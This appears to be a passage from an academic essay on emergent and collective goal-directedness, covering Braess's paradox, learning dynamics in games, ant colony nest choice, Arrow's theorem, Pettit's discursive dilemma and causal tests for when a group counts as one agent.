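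The variation with two mice bears most directly on distributed systems. Both mice smell the cheese, each observes the other's decision, and they move at the same time. This puts a loop in the causal diagram, which the measure doesn't permit. If the mice compete, one that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that game theorists have methods for such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A defender of the measure can reply that the set-up causes part of the trouble, because the loop disappears if each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier. The defender can also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, as long as its habits stay the same. Even with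 these changes, the calculation is still demanding for a thousand ants that all respond to one another. Treating the whole colony as one decision-maker reduces the computation, but deciding whether a group qualifies as one requires separate tests. A quantity may still be objective even if it is too demanding to compute.

Rajcic and Søgaard aren't persuaded by evidence from inside the system either. Xu and Rivera had also fine-tuned a language model in two ways, with a training signal on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on a single random one. They then trained a classifier to recognise the difference from the model's internal activity, and it worked on a second set of mathematics problems as well. Xu and Rivera make a large assumption in treating sparse training signals as a stand-in for goal-directedness. In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks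 on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that their classifier couldn't read the information from the weights. The information must be there, because anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both.

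The remaining objection is that every score depends on choices the observer makes, such as the variables in the diagram, the candidate goals and the rival descriptions. Defenders can accept this, since speed is also defined only relative to a frame of reference, and physicists don't regard it as subjective. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), jbkjr argues, as Dennett did in reply to Nozick's Martians, that observers choose the stance but don't decide whether it succeeds. The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and no such rule exists for converting a score from one list of goals to another. Still, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.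 They prefer simulations in which one can watch goal-directed behaviour develop under different constraints.

### Behaviour in new situations

A high score can also mislead an observer who has made all these choices sensibly, because it summarises behaviour in circumstances the observer has already seen or modelled. Shah raised this objection in a comment on jbkjr's essay. He accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency. But arguments about the dangers of AI concern what a system will do in circumstances unlike any so far, and he asks why a strategy that has worked in familiar circumstances should keep working in those. He thinks the answer requires something else, such as details of the mechanism, empirical trends, or knowledge of the kinds of solution a training process favours.

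In reply, jbkjr said that one can require the attribution to predict new cases as well as old ones. To do so, it will probably have to mirror the causes of the behaviour, which requires assumptions about how the system is built. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions explain why the stance would succeed and don't replace it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed, so the two no longer differ on what the evidence must include. People are used to skipping this step because they know a lot about what other people and animals usually want, but they don't have such knowledge about an unfamiliar kind of system. Another commenter on the essay, Chris Leong, described a metal ball that seems to act with purpose because a magnet controls it. The intentional stance may predict the ball's movements very well while the magnet is there, but those predictions would fail if someone removed it.

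Observers can make the same error about colonies. Suppose that termites seal a breach in the nest wall only when they feel a draught, and that an observer has seen only breaches that let in a draught. "The colony wants a closed nest" and "workers build where air moves" then predict the same repairs, so seeing a thousand more such breaches would not favour either hypothesis. Only the first predicts that termites will also repair a breach in still air, so an experimenter can test the two hypotheses by opening a few breaches of that kind.

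## How local interactions can follow an objective that no part has

Biologists have to guess at a termite colony's goal and test the guess with experiments, because they know too little about how the workers behave. In some simpler distributed systems, the parts follow known rules, so researchers can calculate whether the parts together raise or lower a single function. A function that they raise or lower together is an emergent objective if no part represents or pursues it. Road traffic is the standard example.

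### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each player chooses some resources from a common stock, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Drivers who choose routes through a town are playing such a game, with roads as the resources and minutes as the cost. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has what is now called a potential. For traffic it is

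Φ = Σ over roads r of [ d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r) ],

where d_r(k) is the delay on road r when k drivers use it, and n_r is the number who actually do. For each road, one adds the delay that a single driver would meet, the delay with two drivers, and so on up to the present number. If a road takes one minute per car and has three cars on it, it contributes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the potential. The three drivers together spend 3 × 3 = 9 minutes there, so the potential is not the total travel time.

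Suppose one driver changes route to save time. For each road he leaves, the sum loses its last term, d_r(n_r), which is the delay he had there. For each road he joins, the sum gains a new last term, d_r(n_r + 1), which is the delay he will have there. The potential therefore changes by his new travel time minus his old one. If he saves four minutes, the potential falls by four, regardless of how his change affects other drivers.

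There are only finitely many ways to distribute the drivers over the routes, so Φ can't keep falling with every change forever. If drivers keep making such changes one at a time, they must reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no driver can shorten his own trip by changing route alone. An observer could correctly describe the traffic as seeking a low value of Φ.

The proof assumes that drivers change roads one at a time. If two identical roads join two towns and all the drivers are on one of them, each has a reason to switch. If they all switch at once, the traffic jam moves to the other road and the potential stays the same. The proof also assumes that the delay on a road depends only on the number of cars. If the same traffic slowed each driver by a different amount, there might be no potential.

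### Braess's example

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100. The drivers settle into two equal groups, one on each route, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

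Then a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link and on to End needs 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, so others follow him. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. Likewise, the road from B to End takes at most 40 minutes, while the road from A to End takes 45. Everyone therefore ends up on the new route, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

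| Drivers using the link | Minutes per trip | Total travel time | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 260,000 | 220,020 |
| 500 | 45 with the link, 67.5 without | 258,750 | 208,147.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 320,000 | 160,040 |

In the first row, two roads each contribute (1 + 2 + … + 2,000)/100 = 20,010 to the potential, and two others each contribute 2,000 × 45 = 90,000. In the last row, the two congested roads each contribute (1 + 2 + … + 4,000)/100 = 80,020, and the others contribute nothing.

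The middle row shows the best arrangement for the drivers as a group, with the remaining 3,500 drivers assumed to split evenly between the old routes. Up to that point, each driver who takes the link saves more time than he adds to the others' trips. After that he adds more than he saves, but he still switches because his own trip is shorter. The total travel time rises by more than 60,000 minutes while the potential keeps falling. Something similar seems to have happened in Stuttgart, where investment in the road network failed to improve traffic in 1969 until the city closed a section of new road.

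Each driver wants a short trip, and a traffic planner would want a low total travel time, but no one has a reason to want a low Φ, the emergent objective in this example. The drivers lower Φ anyway because it reflects how each change affects the driver who makes it, but not how it affects the others.

Before the link opened, an observer could easily have misidentified the traffic's objective. With only the two old routes, total travel time and potential are both lowest when 2,000 drivers take each. If roadworks drove some drivers off one route, traffic would return to the even split afterwards, and the observer might conclude that it was minimising total travel time. Every prediction based on that conclusion would have been correct for years. Once the link opened, the observer would have predicted 500 drivers on it, but there would have been 4,000. This is another case of non-identifiability,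 in which only a change in circumstances distinguished the two candidate objectives.

The emergent objective also depends on the road network. Φ is a sum over roads, so opening, closing or widening a road changes the function that the traffic lowers, even though the drivers still want the same thing. Widening a road changes the value of arrangements that were already possible. Adding the free link doesn't change those values but makes new arrangements possible, some with much lower values.

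### Two learners in matching pennies

Some systems of simple, self-interested parts have no emergent objective of this kind. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a penny from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins one from her if they differ. Let x be Ann's leaning towards heads, meaning her probability of showing heads minus her probability of showing tails, and let y be Ben's. Ann's average gain per round is xy and Ben's is −xy. Suppose each of them keeps adjusting in whatever direction would raise their own gain. Then

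dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x.

If Ben leans towards heads, Ann starts to favour heads too. This makes heads a bad choice for Ben, so he moves towards tails, and Ann follows. By the time she favours tails, he is on his way back to heads. The quantity x² + y² stays constant, because its rate of change is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the pair (x, y) moves round a circle and never settles.

After one lap Ann and Ben are back where they started, so any function of their positions returns to its starting value and can't have fallen all the way round. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this game as its smallest example of a Hamiltonian game, a class named after Hamilton's equations in classical mechanics. In these games the players' movements conserve a quantity, much as a planet conserves its energy as it orbits. In this game the quantity is ½(x² + y²). It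 is useful for prediction, but it isn't an objective, because the players neither raise nor lower it.

The same difficulty occurs in machine learning. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces imitations of some data and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real data. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, trained such a pair on points that formed sixteen clusters in a square grid. Under ordinary training, in which each network improves its own score, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later jumped from some to others. They compare this behavior to the circling in matching pennies. There is also no natural way to measure progress, since, as Letcher and colleagues note, neither network's score is a useful guide to the quality of the generator's images.

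Balduzzi and colleagues got the generator to cover all sixteen clusters by adding a term to both networks' update rule. In matching pennies, such a term turns the circle into an inward spiral towards even odds. They point out that the correction may make a player act against its own interest to reach a stable result. A designer can thus give the whole system a quantity to lower by changing how the parts respond to each other, even if each part keeps its own objective.

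### A test for a single function

There is a general test that separates the two kinds of system. Let x₁ to xₙ be the quantities that the parts adjust, and let vᵢ be the rate at which xᵢ changes when the parts are in a given position. The matrix of partial derivatives has the entry ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j, which measures how strongly the adjustment of xᵢ reacts to a small change in xⱼ. On a simply connected region, a smooth flow follows the gradient of one function exactly when this matrix is symmetric everywhere, that is, when

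∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂vⱼ/∂xᵢ for all i and j.

Following the gradient means always moving in the function's steepest uphill direction, or always in its steepest downhill direction, at a speed equal to the slope.

If every vᵢ is the derivative of the same function F with respect to xᵢ, both sides of the equation are the second derivative of F with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ, and they are equal because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Conversely, if the equation holds, the flow has no net circulation around any very small loop. In a simply connected region, small loops can fill any large loop, so there is no net circulation around large loops either. Adding up the flow along a path from a fixed starting point therefore gives a total that depends only on where the path ends, and this total, as a function of the endpoint, is F.

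A region is "simply connected" if any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Water circling a pillar, at a speed inversely proportional to the distance from the pillar's centre, passes the symmetry test everywhere, yet it keeps returning to where it started. The pillar is a hole in the region, so small loops of water can't fill a loop around it.

The test comes from standard vector calculus, and Balduzzi and colleagues apply it to games with any number of players. They split the matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. The players together descend a single function if the antisymmetric part is zero, and the game is Hamiltonian if the symmetric part is zero. In most games, neither part is zero.

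In matching pennies, Ann's rate of adjustment changes by +1 per unit of Ben's leaning, and his changes by −1 per unit of hers, so the matrix is antisymmetric. If both won a penny whenever the coins matched, the rates would be dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x. Both responses would then be +1, and the players' adjustments would together follow the gradient of xy, increasing it. They would normally end up both showing heads or both showing tails. Even odds would still be a Nash equilibrium, but the players would move away from it after almost any small disturbance.

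Players can pass the test even when their interests are completely opposed, as an example from Balduzzi and colleagues shows. One player controls x and wants x² + y² to be small, while the other controls y and wants the same sum to be large. The first therefore moves x towards zero and the second moves y away from it. Neither reacts to the other, so the matrix is symmetric, and together they lower x² − y². Like the drivers with Φ, neither player wants this function to fall, since the first wants y² to be small and the second wants x² to be large.

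### What failing the test leaves open

A system that fails the test is not following the gradient of any function in the variables that the observer has used. The flow may still continually lower some function without taking the steepest way down. For example, in one of the games that Balduzzi and colleagues study, the two players try to lower ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy respectively. Their responses to each other are opposite, as in matching pennies, and ten times as strong as each player's pull towards zero.

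Each player reacts ten times as strongly to the other as to his own distance from zero. The pair still spirals inward because x² + y² falls at every moment, so an observer could correctly say that the system is heading for (0, 0).

The players spiral in to the centre if they adjust continuously, but real learners move in steps, and each step along the tangent of a curve lands slightly outside it. One can calculate that the players in this game reach the centre only if the step size is below about 0.02. When Balduzzi and colleagues tried three step sizes, the players converged extremely slowly at 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032, and diverged rapidly at 0.1. The three pairs had the same aims and information, and differed only in step size.

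The test also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose Ann and Ben both win when the coins match, but Ann learns twice as fast, so that dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = x. The matrix is no longer symmetric, because it has a 2 opposite a 1. Yet their shared gain xy still never falls, since its rate of change is 2y² + x². Measuring Ann's leaning in different units makes the matrix symmetric again. So a matrix that is not symmetric doesn't rule out a common objective, because the parts may only be working at different speeds.

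The existence of a function that falls as a system evolves means little by itself. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact space has a function that never rises along the flow and that falls everywhere except at points where the flow returns to its start, or would return after arbitrarily small nudges. This resembles Shah's point that every policy has a utility function. Such a function is informative only if someone can write it down without first working out where the flow goes, as Rosenthal did for traffic.

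Finally, failing the test implies nothing about the parts. Ann and Ben each have a perfectly clear goal throughout.

### Ant colonies and decoys

Nobody can write down the matrix of partial derivatives for an ant colony. Biologists have instead tested whether a colony's choices are consistent enough to come from a single ranking of the options. If a colony ranks nest sites by a fixed function of their qualities, adding a third, unwanted site should not change its preference between the other two.

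Individual animals, including people, often fail this test. Suppose an animal that values both darkness and narrow entrances must choose between a darker nest site and one with a narrower entrance. An experimenter then adds a decoy, a site clearly worse than the dark one but not clearly worse than the narrow-entrance one. The decoy makes the dark site look better by comparison, and some animals that would have chosen the narrow entrance now choose the dark site. No fixed function that scores each site on its own qualities can produce this reversal.

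In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (2009), Edwards and Pratt ran such a test on *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant whose colonies live in cavities as small as an acorn. They offered colonies two nest sites that differed in several attributes, so that neither was clearly superior, and then added a relatively unattractive third. The colonies' preference between the original two showed no decoy effect. However, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the result leaves open whether a single ant would have done any worse.

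In *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011), Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave lone ants and whole colonies of the related species *Temnothorax rugatulus* the same kind of choice. Decoys changed the preferences of the lone ants but not those of the colonies, so the colonies chose more consistently than their individual ants. The reverse can happen in an election, where voters with consistent preferences can produce majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

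The likely explanation is that most ants in a colony never choose between sites. An ant that knows only one site has nothing to compare it with, so a decoy cannot mislead it. Colonies choose through recruitment. An ant that accepts a site brings nestmates to it, some of these bring others, and the colony usually moves to the site that gains ants fastest. Pratt told Scientific American, in *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, that he and Edwards had expected the ants to behave irrationally.

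*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple rule that would work in this way.

Each ant either rejects a site and keeps searching, or accepts it and starts to recruit. According to the same paper, a model built on this threshold rule reproduces colonies' choices, although ants can compare sites. Suppose that 30 per cent of visiting ants accept the dark site, 20 per cent the narrow one and 5 per cent the decoy. If ants find all three equally often, the dark site gains recruiters one and a half times as fast as the narrow one, with or without the decoy, and recruitment then widens the lead.

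Other experiments suggest that colonies and lone ants do decide differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, start from the finding that colonies suffer less than lone ants from choice overload, in which more options lead to worse decisions. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, lone ants also take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are dissimilar, while colonies take less time. One would expect the lone ants' delay if they weigh the two nests against each other.

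Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies had no advantage over lone ants when the task was easy. The errors a lone ant makes when choosing a home may also be a poor guide to how she behaves in a group, since natural selection has mostly acted on ants that choose together.

The decoy experiments support treating the colony as having a ranking of nest sites that no individual ant needs to have. The ranking comes from the ants' acceptance rates and recruitment, just as the potential comes from the drivers' choices and the roads. But the experiments rule out only one kind of inconsistency, in one kind of decision. They also don't show that the ranking is the same in all conditions, and ants' nest choices do depend on how harsh their surroundings are.

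### Natural selection as a maximiser

Natural selection shaped the ants' acceptance rates, and many biologists have described selection as a process that maximises fitness. No agent does the maximising, and researchers disagree about whether there is even a function that selection always increases.

In the simplest case of natural selection, a population follows an objective, higher mean fitness, that no organism in it needs to have. Organisms in this model reproduce asexually, and each type has a fixed fitness, meaning an average number of offspring. In each generation, the mean fitness of the population rises by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The fitter type grows to 54.5 per cent of the next generation, and the mean rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Since a variance is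 never negative, selection in this model never lowers mean fitness.

This changes when an organism's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose every organism starts with a fitness of 10, and a share p of the population cooperates. Each cooperator loses 1 unit of fitness, and everybody, including the cheats, gains 3p. Cheats then have a fitness of 10 + 3p and cooperators 9 + 3p. Because cheats are always ahead by 1, they take over, and the mean fitness, 10 + 2p, falls from 12 when all cooperate to 10 when none do. Like Braess's drivers, the population ends up worse off through a series of individual improvements.

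Selection can even cycle. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types with different throat colours. Aggressive orange males take over the territories of blue males, yellow males sneak matings in the territories of orange males, and blue males successfully guard their mates against yellow males. When one type is common, the type that beats it has an advantage, so the three take turns being common. As in matching pennies, no function of their shares could keep rising through a complete cycle.

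The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher claimed in 1930, in his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Mean fitness does not always rise, though many readers took the theorem to say that it does. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant only the change that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant, and that the environment includes the other organisms. In a continuous version of the example with cheats, when half the population cooperates, selection directly raises mean fitness at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. The loss of cooperators meanwhile lowers everyone's fitness at a rate of 0.75, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.5. On Price's reading the theorem is true, but it describes the increase that would occur if the environment stayed constant, which it does not.

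The biologist Alan Grafen has defended a different kind of maximisation, in which each organism acts as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. In a series of papers he calls the formal Darwinism project, Grafen looks for mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem that an individual organism might face. One link is roughly that if every organism already does as well as its options allow, selection will not favour any of the alternatives. Critics reply that such links don't show that a population will ever reach this state, or stay there if it does. Grafen's supporters can answer that biologists need the links only to justify asking what a trait is for.

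The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, as people do when they speak of Mother Nature choosing the best design. He is much more sympathetic to treating organisms as agents, provided they have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that their different traits contribute to a single overall goal. Selection lacks this unity in cases like the cheats and the lizards, where it favours one type after another without improving anything overall.

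Even organisms can lack unity of purpose. Some mice carry a set of genes called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it impairs his sperm that lack it. Two copies usually kill the embryo or leave a male sterile. These genes spread at the expense of the rest of the mouse. Honeybee colonies have similar conflicts. Workers sometimes lay their own eggs, and other workers eat most of them. Although the bees' reproductive interests differ, the hive behaves like a single organism partly because the workers police one another.

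## When a group can be treated as one agent

People in companies and committees usually rely on an aggregation rule, a procedure such as a vote or a weighted sum that turns the members' preferences into a group choice. Even when each member's preferences are perfectly consistent, voting can produce a set of group choices that fits no goal, not even a blend of the members' goals.

### Three owners and three plans

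Clara, David and Emma own a bakery and have to decide what to do with the year's profit. They could open a second shop, buy a new oven or put the money into savings.

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Shop | Oven | Savings |
| David | Oven | Savings | Shop |
| Emma | Savings | Shop | Oven |

They vote on the plans two at a time. Clara and Emma prefer the shop to the oven, so the shop wins two to one. Clara and David prefer the oven to savings, so the oven wins that vote. But David and Emma prefer savings to the shop, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in 1785.

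No utility function can represent the bakery's preferences, because it would have to rate the shop above the oven, the oven above savings, and savings above the shop. Whichever option the bakery chooses, two of its three owners would prefer another. Like the person who kept swapping fruit, the owners could pay for three changes of plan in a row and end up with the original one.

Only some combinations of preferences produce a cycle. If each of the three owners picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a cycle would be 12 in 216, or about 5.6 per cent. Real preferences aren't random, so the actual share could be much lower or higher.

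### What Arrow's theorem adds

The owners might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings solves the problem in general. He asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
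- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure meets all of these conditions except in the simplest cases. Majority voting meets them when there are only two options, for example, but with three or more options and any finite number of members above one, every procedure breaks at least one condition. Condorcet's cycle is therefore an instance of a general problem, and replacing majority voting with another procedure only changes which condition fails.

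One such procedure gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. It can't produce a cycle, because it ranks the options by their totals. But suppose the bakery has five owners. Three rank the shop first, the oven second and savings third, while two rank the oven first, savings second and the shop third. The oven wins seven points to six. If those two owners then decide that savings is the worst plan, the shop moves up to second place in their rankings, gains two points and wins eight to seven. The group has reversed its ranking of the shop and the oven, although no owner has changed their mind about which is better.

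The first of Arrow's conditions is the easiest to give up, because many groups never face every combination of rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces no cycles and the median member's favourite beats every alternative. Preferences are single-peaked if one can place the options along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences about a single quantity, such as how much to spend, often fit this description.

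The bakery's owners don't have preferences like this. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, notes that Black's result rules out such preferences for any profile that produces Condorcet's paradox, and recommends checking the possible orders one by one. A shortcut is to notice that, with such preferences, the middle of three options on a line can't be anybody's last choice. Each of the bakery's plans is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

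Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If the owners could state what each plan is worth to them in euros, they could add up the amounts and choose the plan with the highest total. Totals can't form a cycle, so the bakery would have a utility function. But the owners would have to accept money as a common measure of what they want, and they would need a reason to report the amounts honestly.

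### Majorities that contradict each other

The intentional stance assigns beliefs to a system as well as desires, and voting can make a group's beliefs inconsistent too. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives several examples. The first, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), is based on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges decide whether a defendant must pay for an injury. The law makes him liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he owed the victim a duty of care.

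| Judge | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly to his own findings, but the majority's three answers contradict the law. If the court votes on liability, the defendant pays nothing. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, he has to pay. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only C supports both.

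Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In one of his examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They support the plan only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the plan. But each premise has the support of two workers, so a company that reasoned from the majority's view on each premise would adopt the plan they all oppose.

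The votes can take place months apart. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending. If it wants to balance the budget, its earlier votes commit it to cutting other spending, but a majority may well favour an increase. The members needn't have agreed on their reasons in any of the three votes, and the party's commitments can come to conflict even if every member is consistent.

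### Groups that reason as groups

Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved in 2002 that other voting rules share majority voting's problem. Suppose a rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgements, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. If the propositions are logically connected as in the court case, no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements. To be consistent, a group has to let its answers to some questions determine its answers to others.

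Pettit argues that groups with a common purpose will be under great pressure to "collectivize reason", which means applying the demands of consistency to the group's judgements as a whole. Such a group has to make judgements about what to do, and over time these form a record. Sooner or later the record implies an answer to a new question. If the group ignores that answer, it will act on contradictory judgements, some of which must work against its purpose, and it will lose the confidence of its members and of outsiders.

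The party could do this in September by refusing the extra spending that most of its members want, or by allowing the spending and reversing its earlier decision on taxes or defence. Pettit thinks that groups will sometimes reverse themselves but can't make a habit of it, because nobody would take seriously a party that dropped its commitments whenever they became inconvenient. In either case, to be rational the group has to overrule a majority of its members on at least one question, and in the workers' case it overrules all of them.

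Pettit regards this gap as evidence that the group is an agent in its own right. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that saying a group believes something is only an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. That can't be what it means if the company accepts a pay sacrifice that no worker supports. Pettit grants that groups are unusual agents. They perceive and remember only through their members, and their judgements are yes or no, not matters of degree, and cover only matters related to the group's purpose. But he sees no good reason to deny that a system has beliefs and intentions if it forms, revises and acts on them as a rational agent would. This is close to Dennett's position, but Pettit adds a procedure that helps explain why the intentional stance would work.

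Members can manipulate this procedure, however. Worker A believes that the danger is serious and the loss of pay bearable, but that the protection won't work. If the company votes on the premises, A can defeat the sacrifice by also voting "no" on the danger, because one of the other workers already doubts that it is serious. An observer who knows what the workers want could predict this vote, but one who treats the company as a sincere reasoner would get the result wrong. Critics of group agency conclude that we should explain the decision by the members' strategies rather than the group's supposed beliefs. The objection is strongest for small groups whose members can guess each other's votes. In a large organisation, few people know whether their vote will be decisive, and even a dishonest vote goes into the record that later decisions have to be consistent with.

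Some empirical evidence also counts against Pettit's conclusion. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to group minds, and finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It suggests that people expect less rationality from majority voting than from an individual agent. On this view, the theorems are about how to design institutions and don't reveal any additional agents. Someone who only wants to predict what a company will do can accept this and still use the minutes of its earlier meetings, as long as the company tends to follow them.

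### Testing a group by intervention

Many groups keep no minutes and have no procedure for reasoning together. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test that could also apply to these groups. They treat a group as a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one rational decision-maker correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions.

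The test starts with a detailed causal model of the members and their surroundings. For each variable, such as a member's action or a payoff, the model includes a mechanism, the rule that determines the variable's value. A member's mechanism is his policy. An intervention replaces a mechanism, for example by changing what an action leads to or what somebody wants. The observer also needs two translations. One, called τ, converts the values V of the detailed variables into values V* of the simpler ones. The other, ω, converts an intervention y on the detailed model into an intervention on the simpler one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if

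P_detailed(τ(V) after y) = P_simple(V* after ω(y))

for every intervention y that has a translation. In other words, one can make a change in the detailed model, work out what happens and translate the result, or translate the change first and work out what happens in the simpler model. Both routes must give the same probabilities. They must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the simpler model has a decision-maker whose policy always maximises the expected value of one utility function, the group behaves like a single agent with that goal.

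This requirement is stricter than fitting a record of past choices, because the model must be right about changes that may never have occurred. A constant utility function still fits any behavior, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Sharing a goal isn't enough for a group to pass the test. In one example, two players each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore omits an outcome that the pair can reach, so the pair fails the test. If each player assumed that the other would adapt to his choice, both would choose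 1 and the pair would pass. Whether two people with the same goal form one agent can therefore depend on how each reasons about the other.

### The actor and the critic

In the opposite case, no part has the goal that best predicts the whole. For example, an actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor towards actions the critic rates highly and the critic towards accurate predictions. Neither part maximises the reward itself. The actor would pick a useless action if the critic overrated it, and the critic does as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

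Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single step. The actor takes action 0 or 1, which leads to state 0 or 1, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic loses the square of its prediction error, so its best prediction for action a is the true average reward,

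q(a) = r₀(1 − s_a) + r₁s_a.

The actor chooses the action with the higher q. If s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.7, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, the predictions are 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor changes to action 0.

A single agent that maximised the reward directly would make the same choice in both cases. The algebra shows that this holds for all values of s and r, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction and its agent's utility is the reward. This resolves a puzzle about the design. An established method for reading incentives from causal diagrams implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to control the state, yet the learner as a whole seems to have one. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested redrawing the system as a single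 agent, and the abstraction provides the justification they did not give.

However, the simpler model covers only some interventions. It has no critic, so changes to the critic have no equivalent in it. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always predicted a high reward for action 0, the actor would choose action 0 even when action 1 would bring a higher reward. An observer would then need the detailed model. The example also assumes that the critic has already learned to predict perfectly. The framework describes systems in equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't naturally handle learners that are still adjusting to each other, including those whose behavior cycles.

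### Parts that never adjust

Sometimes one can rule out a collective agent in advance. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model under two conditions. Each part that makes up the group must keep the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The simpler model must also preserve every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends. (The proof uses a strict form of abstraction, in which every possible change to the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.)

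The condition about information keeps us from mistaking a change in a group's inputs for a change in its policy. Suppose that guards always open a gate for a red card and never for a blue one, but the simpler model records only that someone showed a card. If the mix of cards changed from mostly blue to mostly red, the gate would open for a larger share of cards, and the guards would seem to have changed their policy.

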